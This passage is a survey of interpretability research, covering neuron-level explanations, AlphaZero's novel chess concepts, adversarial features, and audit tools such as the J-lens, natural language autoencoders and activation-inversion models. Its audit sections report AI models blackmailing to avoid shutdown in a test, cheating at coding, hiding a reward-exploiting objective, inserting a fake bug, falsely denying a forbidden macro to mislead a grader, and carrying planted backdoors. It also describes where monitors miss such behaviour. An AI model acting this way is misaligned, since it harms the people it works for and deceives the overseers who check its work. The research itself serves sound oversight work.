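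Cammarata considered positive and negative activations separately for each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B, and estimated that about 90 percent of these activation signs had one main function. About 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, the interpretable share was 1.7 percent by the most generous measure.

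Better tools explain some of that jump, but it also depends on how broadly one defines a single job. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so it has one job only if these are grouped together. Cammarata acknowledges this, calling the percentages a rough guide and the whole argument a working hypothesis.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), made the claim easier to test. It studied a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9 percent. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random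 text 95 percent of the time. Its simulations of the neuron's strong activations also repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by ablating that neuron.

These tests are much stronger than checking whether a label sounds right, but random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentions the Titanic is enough to distinguish text about shipwrecks from recipes. An overseer may need to know whether the neuron also fires for a sinking ferry.

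In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They read these contributions with the J-lens, so the result is most informative about contributions that correspond to words.

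The number of neurons a model uses is a bigger obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

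Even spread over dozens of layers, 286,000 neurons is thousands per layer, compared with about 25 active J-lens vectors. If 3 percent of those neurons were still unexplained, that would be roughly 8,600 neurons contributing to every token. inneratom-ai also re-examined the Qwen model that Goodfire had tested. When the neurons that process every token are counted, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 percent. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same limit on loss. These results don't show whether the neurons are legible, which the group plans to test next.

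Other critics doubt that being able to interpret individual neurons would mean understanding the model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent don't necessarily conflict, because researchers could know that one neuron adds "John" without knowing why thousands of neurons together led a model to recommend John for a job.

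testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but recalls that researchers originally wanted interpretability to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data. A description based on familiar text may fail there. Munigety saw a mild version of this after rewording the GPT-2 prompts to "it was Tom who handed a drink to". The name features still fired almost as strongly as before, but ablating them had less than half the effect. A monitor that watched only whether those features fired would have noticed hardly any change, even though the model had come to depend on them much less.

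## Do models have concepts that people lack?

At least one model, the self-taught chess program AlphaZero, probably has concepts that people lack. Researchers found patterns in it that don't seem to appear in human games, and four of the world's best players chose its moves more often after studying examples of them. The patterns often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. There is much less evidence about concepts that people couldn't learn at all, partly because the researchers kept only patterns that another program could learn from examples.

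### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the network had developed many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) looked for concepts in the network that people don't have.

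They started from positions in AlphaZero's own games. In each, they compared the continuation the program preferred with a worse one that it had considered. If a concept motivates the better continuation, it should be more strongly present there. Let *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the better and worse continuations. The researchers looked for a vector *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

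and whose entries have the smallest possible sum of absolute values. That second condition pushes most entries to zero, which should remove irrelevant information. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy both conditions, so the search presumably also requires some minimum gap. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

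They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games seemed richer than human ones. In one of them, which has 16,384 dimensions, activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and activations from grandmasters' games had a rank of 7,857. AlphaZero's games therefore span at least 412 dimensions that the human games don't. Rank doesn't measure how much variance those dimensions hold or how much AlphaZero's play depends on them. Some of the dimensions may also reflect the different positions in the two sets rather than new ideas, although the encoded boards themselves had almost the same rank (728 and 730).

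Next, the researchers checked whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's example positions. They trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of the examples, tested it on the others, and compared its progress with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. On the remaining concepts, brief training on examples taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

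The last filter was for novelty. The researchers rebuilt *v* as closely as possible from *k* directions found in human games, then from *k* directions found in AlphaZero's games, and compared the squared lengths of what was left over:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

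A positive score shows only a weak form of novelty. Suppose *v* has length 1, and the human directions leave 0.40 of its squared length unexplained while AlphaZero's leave 0.35. The score is 0.05, so *v* could pass even though the human directions explain most of it. AlphaZero's directions also have an advantage because *v* came from AlphaZero's games. Both sets of directions describe how AlphaZero's network represents positions. The score can show that a pattern is rarer in human play, but a grandmaster may know the idea and consider it too risky to use.

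### What four grandmasters learned

In a more direct test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The players first looked for the best moves on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

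| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error suggests.

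It is also unclear why the players improved. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. Comparing them with a second group who studied solutions for unrelated concepts would help settle this, because the second group should improve just as much if that explanation is right. The researchers made a similar comparison with the student programs, which did better with the concept's own examples than with random positions. Four players are too few to estimate how well grandmasters in general would learn these concepts, but a single player's improvement would show that a person can learn one, if the cause were clear.

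One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, attacking a knight and tempting the opponent to drive the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough to justify sacrificing the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, which would otherwise have lost the game. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but this combination was new to the grandmaster, who went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

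Schut and colleagues can't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The concept may be real but have no short description, or the vector may group positions that share very little. The improvement on new puzzles is modest evidence that the concept is real. If it is, an overseer might learn to recognise a concept from examples before anyone could define it.

### Human concepts in later layers

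Another way to look for a gap between human and model concepts is to test whether probes can still detect human concepts in a network's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this in an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half). Probe accuracy was about 70–85 percent in layers 2 and 5, but had fallen to 50–65 percent by layer 15.

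Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers process information in an alien way. A simpler explanation is that these layers mainly choose a move, and once the network has used the knight's position to do that, it no longer needs to represent the position. The last few layers of Claude similarly shift to predicting the next token. When a probe fails, the concept has become harder to read, but a nonhuman concept hasn't necessarily replaced it.

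The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost 1 to 12 percentage points, averaging just under 8, which is less than the 10 to 20 percent the paper reports. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning the concepts. The network plays this variant far worse, at close to amateur level, which supports their interpretation. But the drop could also have occurred because the probes learned features that merely accompany a concept in ordinary games. Logistic probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse on all six concepts, probably because 240 positions are too few to fit a probe in 1,024 dimensions.

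### Patterns in pictures that people can't see

An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes exploit real patterns in the data. If a picture *x* has a label *y* that is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature *f* is useful when the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over all pictures is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if that average becomes negative when an adversary makes the small change to each picture that lowers *y* · *f*(*x*) the most.

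To test whether such features are useful on their own, the researchers altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They changed each one imperceptibly so that a network classified it differently. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be classified as a cat, and the researchers would then label it "cat". They trained a new network on thousands of pictures like this and tested it on ordinary photographs.

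The network was right 63.3 percent of the time when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that relied on what people see would call every dog a cat and score close to zero, but this one still scored 43.7 percent. It must have learned something predictive that people can't see in the pictures.

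*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a different account of what that something is. Li and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of pictures in other ways, such as by having them fill in missing parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to training on ordinary pictures. In the worst case, the features that people can't see scored 0.307 on CIFAR-10, while robust ones scored 0.791. Li and colleagues conclude that the features people can't see are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. That makes them poor candidates for concepts that every intelligent system would discover, but an overseer still has to understand whatever shortcuts a particular model uses.

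*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial changes work through overlapping features. If a hundred features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the "cat" reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if a cat were there. The change looks like noise because the hundred features have nothing else in common. On this account, people could understand every feature, and the pattern they can't see is only interference between features.

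The evidence is good in small artificial networks, where more superposition made attacks more effective and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and had to use sparse autoencoder error as a stand-in for superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by finding that, in artificial data, training against attacks made networks drop exactly the non-robust features, leaving fewer to pack together. Both accounts may be incomplete, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds that some attacks exploit blind spots in one network's weights and don't use predictive features.

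Even where the features are real, people may not lack the concept. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that occur together with patterns people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them. If so, people are limited by their eyesight, and an instrument that made the patterns visible would remove that limit.

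### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Contradictions among listed concepts may warn an overseer that the list omits one the model uses, as Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Concept frustration*. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but going down into the Earth brings both closer, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

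In general, let *s*₁₂ be the similarity between the model's directions for two listed concepts, and let *s*₁ₕ and *s*₂ₕ be their similarities to some unlisted direction. The three are frustrated if *s*₁₂ and the product *s*₁ₕ × *s*₂ₕ have opposite signs. In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so *s*₁₂ is negative. Depth, the unlisted direction, opposes both, so the product is positive. The similarities have to give more weight to directions that affect the model's decision, because the problem didn't show up in plain cosines.

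Parisini and colleagues also derive how much accuracy a model loses if it can use only the listed concepts. They assume that the concepts are normally distributed and that the answer depends on whether a weighted sum of them is positive. The best possible accuracy is then

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(*S*/*R*)

where *S* is the variance of the part of the sum that the listed concepts can predict, and *R* is the variance of the rest. Suppose the sum has one listed concept with variance 1 and one hidden concept, which also has independent variation of 1. If the two concepts are unrelated, *S* and *R* are equal and accuracy is 75 percent. If the hidden concept tends to rise by half as much as the listed one, accuracy is 81 percent, and if it tends to fall by half as much, 65 percent. A hidden concept therefore does the most damage when it works against the ones on the list.

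The evidence from real data is thin. In one test, the task was to detect sarcastic headlines, and the listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment. Emotional intensity goes up with both, although they oppose each other. Frustration was higher when the researchers left intensity off the list than when they included it. Omitting a concept had the same effect in a test with photographs of gulls and terns. Both results were barely significant (p = 0.0488). The omitted concepts were also ordinary ones that the researchers already knew, so the tests don't show that the method would find a concept nobody has. In a real audit, the auditor would have no complete list to compare against and would have to judge whether a single frustration score was too high. That score is based on the most contradictory direction in a large dictionary, so it might be high by chance.

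### A new word for a model's concept

Overseers who find an unfamiliar concept still need a way to discuss it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that this will take new words. It allows that a long enough description in ordinary language might cover any concept, but argues that such descriptions would be cumbersome and hard to combine.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to make such words. They added a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only that token's input vector, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" paired with answers that showed the concept. Across seven concepts, such as flattery and very short answers, using the new word closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples.

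Gemma could also partly explain the new words. The researchers asked it what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and put the summary into a prompt in place of the word. This closed 83 percent of the gap on average, but only 32 percent for a word that made Gemma say "like" more often. Some of this result may be due to the stronger model, because Gemma's replies can show the behaviour as well as describe it, and the stronger model could have noticed the behaviour itself.

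Gemma gave the odd synonym "lack" for a new token that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, which had not been trained on the new token. For these models, "lack" apparently has a meaning that people don't give it. If words also have such meanings in models' internal representations, an overseer could misunderstand a familiar word in a J-lens readout.

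People chose nearly all these concepts, so the results show that a model can explain a concept people already have. The closest thing to a machine's own concept was "an answer that Gemini would consider more probable". Gemma gave such answers 67 percent of the time with a trained word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples. But this experiment didn't test whether Gemma could explain the word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, leaves open under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

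Researchers could next train a word on AlphaZero-style examples, or on passages that strongly activate an unexplained SAE feature, and then ask the model what the word means. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead uses trained words for control. It trains a word for an unwanted trait, uses that word as the system prompt during further training, and removes it before deployment.

### Will stronger models share more of people's concepts?

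Two hypotheses predict that capable systems will largely share concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that anything that learns to predict the world efficiently, whether a person or a machine, should find the few quantities that summarize a physical system. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about it that matters from a distance depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn more tasks, even when one network is trained on pictures and another on text, because they all model the same reality.

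Vision networks share some dimensions with one another and with people, which fits both hypotheses, but those networks learned from photographs that people chose. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games. McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in it, which is good evidence that two very different learners can arrive at the same ideas. However, AlphaZero and human players had the same rules and goal, and different learners may be less likely to share concepts outside a game.

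Agreement between human and model concepts might also weaken once a system is better than people. Many human chess concepts, such as the value of each piece, are rules of thumb that save calculation, and a program that calculates much further ahead needs them less. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of pieces. But they deliberately searched among the concepts it learned last, so their results can't show whether its concepts became less like human ones as it improved.

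Researchers could test this by running the same search on many versions of a program, from beginner to far above world champion. If human games accounted for the concepts of the strongest versions about as well as those of weaker ones, that would favour convergence. It would count against convergence if human games accounted for the concepts steadily less well as versions improved beyond human level, particularly if people also found the later concepts harder to learn. Repeating the search on programs trained from different random starting points would show whether any strong player would discover the unfamiliar concepts or whether they are quirks of one network.

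Strong systems might also come to share concepts with one another that people lack. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that language models of the same family can pass on traits through data that looks meaningless to people, so these models seem to share some structure that people don't. If unrelated systems also shared such structure, that would support the Platonic hypothesis, but overseers would still have to learn the concepts.

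## What have audits of model activations caught and missed?

Audits of activations have caught language models recognising tests, preparing to cheat and acting on hidden goals when their output gave little sign of it. Known misses include a three-digit number that triggered a planted behaviour, and test awareness that a model had stated elsewhere in the same response. People could already name nearly everything the audits caught, partly because of how the tools' search targets are chosen.

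A probe detects only the concept that researchers trained it on. The J-lens doesn't require researchers to choose concepts in advance, but it returns only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences that a second model can turn back into activations, can reveal a concept nobody thought to test for, if words can express the concept and mentioning it helps the reconstruction. An NLA also takes far more compute than the J-lens, because it generates up to about 500 tokens for every activation.

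### Words the model didn't say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

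To test whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers ablated the directions for 28 tokens such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation. With it, the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

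The fall in stated awareness is partly a result of the method, because the ablated directions are the ones that make the model more likely to say such words. The rise in blackmail is better evidence that test awareness had been restraining the model. But the model still declined to blackmail in 93 percent of the ablated runs, often on ethical grounds, so test awareness can't have been the only restraint. Ablating 28 unrelated directions would help show whether general damage to the model caused some of the 13 blackmail attempts.

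Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat at coding. It was trained first on documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training that only partly fixed the problem. At each stage, Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which didn't mention any test it could cheat on. They made its response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared among the top ten tokens. These words were common at all three stages and almost absent in a version without the cheating documents or the later training.

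The deception words were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating. The readout may therefore partly reflect how the documents described cheating, and the same words might not appear in a model that learned to cheat purely by trial and error. On prompts unrelated to coding, the deception words didn't appear at any stage, so an auditor who asked only general questions would have missed them.

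Another model had a hidden objective. Its training taught it that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The J-lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens at the start of responses to all three kinds of prompt tested, including plain questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". It listed neither word for a version of the model without the objective. The older logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model at the same positions. The J-lens clearly succeeded here, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list that also included "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

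The J-lens has also picked up misbehaviour that nobody planted. While Anthropic was auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it wrote any word suggesting deception.

Selected transcripts like this one don't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise. A test by Gurnee and colleagues gives a rough idea. They scored about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" registered in the J-lens. An NLA had flagged 198 of these positions as showing unspoken test awareness. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one 85 percent of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 77 percent of the flagged positions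 also catches 23 percent of the rest. The J-lens would then pick out about 150 positions that the NLA also flagged and over 21,000 that it did not. The researchers present this two-word score as a proof of concept and expect that a better one is possible.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train an NLA as follows:

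1. They make three copies of the model they want to study. One stays unchanged and supplies activations from a single layer. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's input vector and writes a description. The third, the reconstructor, reads the description and outputs an activation.
2. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
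3. They switch to reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations and learns to favour those that give the most accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps training on the same descriptions, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original style.

They measure success by the share of variance explained, where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation:

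1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The share is typically 30 to 40 percent after the second step and 60 to 80 percent at the end. All activations are first scaled to the same length, so these figures exclude any information in their original lengths.

The procedure doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

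Anthropic has used NLAs in several audits before releasing a model. In the most convincing case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a distressed message written in English. The message mentioned vodka, but NLA descriptions already referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA descriptions led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they confirmed this without the NLA by finding such examples.

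When Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor J-lens readouts of the same conversation, no Russian-related words appeared before "vodka", and the auditor wrongly concluded that the model hadn't yet represented the user as Russian. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four of the six transcripts compared, even though taking the correct answers from the NLA study favoured the NLA.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. NLA descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found signs of unspoken reasoning about a grader while training Claude Opus 4.8.

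The results on test awareness are more systematic. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of awareness in 16 percent of tests of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations.

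On the blackmail test, however, the NLA flagged suspicion of a test in fewer transcripts than the model's own written reasoning showed it. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a model states its suspicion in 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 72 percent of the time. But even tokens right next to such statements gave descriptions that didn't mention a test. A low NLA rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

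The summary also describes an auditing game that used a version of the model with the hidden objective. Automated auditors with an NLA identified the underlying motive 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with under 3 percent for auditors with other tools. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor using it could have found the biases without learning what connected them.

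### Descriptions that sound right

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in those descriptions. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description of the activation correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but gave the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

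The descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

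Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by comparing true descriptions of activations with other descriptions. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of different activations. It won only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims had been falsified, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

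Lek and colleagues also cite a study in which Zhang and Turner started training NLAs in different ways. The NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well, but some gave less plausible descriptions than others. A good reconstruction score therefore provides little assurance that a description is true, yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that this score is the main criterion NLA users apply.

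Checking claims against the source text catches invented names and quotations, but it can't distinguish a conclusion the model reached but didn't state from one the NLA made up. Auditors mostly want to learn what isn't in the text. The most useful claim in the descriptions, "The user is Russian", had no support in the English message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over specific details and giving more weight to claims that recur across nearby tokens, because both were more often true. This advice is sensible, but an auditor who follows it could dismiss the one description that gives an exact date or number on which a model's behaviour depends.

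Training can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer isn't rewarded for including the word. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" identifies the original direction as right. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

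Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training made an NLA worse at revealing when a passage was written and which technique a model had used on a maths problem, even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate but less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected. Neither longer training nor a better recipe made the descriptions better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint.

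### Writing examples instead of descriptions

A newer tool avoids having to judge whether a description is true. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a language model to take a direction *v* and write text that produces activations pointing the same way. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. To check an example *x*, they run the original model on it and find the token whose activation aligns best with the direction:

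score = max over tokens *t* of cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*))

The same score serves as the reward during training. Anyone with the model can check whether an example activates the direction.

The researchers tested the MAEM on 512 SAE features that it hadn't seen in training. The best of eight examples activated the feature 89 percent of the time. For 6.5 percent of the features, none of 64 examples worked. In a larger sample, people could easily have guessed the type of feature it handled best:

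| What defines the feature | Features that none of eight examples activated |
|---|---|
| A topic | 1.6% |
| A word | 4.5% |
| A named person, place or thing | 14.2% |
| A position in a list or table | 25.2% |
| Numbers | 27.3% |
| Copying earlier text | 34.4% |
| A fixed template | 37.7% |

The failures aren't due to a shortage of text that activates these features. In a scan of 61 million tokens, the median failing feature was active 2,760 times. Another language model, given 16 real passages that activated each feature, failed to write working examples for about 5 percent of the 512 features, compared with 11 percent for the MAEM. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction alone doesn't reveal the layout or context in which these features occur. If they are right, other tools that read one direction at a time should also do poorly on these features.

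An example that activates a feature also doesn't show everything the feature responds to. One feature responds to reports of many kinds of scientific discovery, but the MAEM's strongest examples for it were nearly all about analyses that identified "numerous" or "dozens" of known things. Across the test features, descriptions based on MAEM examples covered 38 percent of the real passages that activated the features, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on real text.

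The researchers then planted 48 backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Each backdoor was a small addition to the model's weights that detected the trigger by measuring the activation along one direction and produced the response by adding to the activation along another. The trigger was an ordinary word for 32 of them (for example, "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy") and a three-digit code for the other 16 (for example, "864" led to phrases about Sleeping Beauty).

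| What the text names | MAEM | Search of real text |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger, when it is a word | 69% | 49% |
| The trigger, when it is a code | 0% | 5% |
| The response to a word | 85% | 2% |
| The response to a code | 21% | 2% |

These figures are upper limits because reversing both directions leaves the backdoor unchanged, and the researchers kept whichever sign gave the better result. When both signs are counted, 35 percent of the MAEM's examples named the trigger word, and still none named a code.

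An auditor using the MAEM on the "864" backdoor might learn that the model was prone to talk about Sleeping Beauty, but not when. One hint was that 24 percent of the examples written for the code triggers contained some number, often in equations or running totals. Someone who guessed that the trigger was a three-digit code could try all 1,000. Missing the trigger is more serious if it is a kind of pattern that nobody would guess, such as a position in a table combined with an unusual date format. The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers gave the MAEM the backdoor's own directions, which an auditor would first have to find.

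Running the model to check the examples didn't always help either. For the directions that produce the response to a trigger word, the best MAEM example scored 0.066 on average, almost the same as the 0.065 for a random direction's best match among 10 million passages of real text. Many of the MAEM's examples named the right response, but an auditor couldn't have known that from their scores.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also compared the tools on directions built from texts that share a known concept. A language model used each tool's output to pick the concept from ten options.

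| Source of the clues | Text concepts | Code concepts | Maths concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| NLA | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| J-lens | 85% | 48% | 24% |
| Real examples of the concept | 99% | 83% | 50% |

All three tools did much worse on code and maths, partly because the judge identified only half of the maths concepts even from real examples. The judge also missed a text concept that the MAEM had found. For a direction representing structured lists, all 64 of the MAEM's examples were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge picked a concept based on that content. Human auditors could easily make the same mistake, since people also tend to notice a text's subject before its layout.

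### Faults that researchers planted

Most of these detection rates come from faults that researchers planted. Researchers can therefore count the misses, which nobody can do for an ordinary model. But they have to describe a fault before they can plant it, so these tests measure how well the tools find faults that people can name. Even the three-digit codes, which have no theme, can be named exactly.

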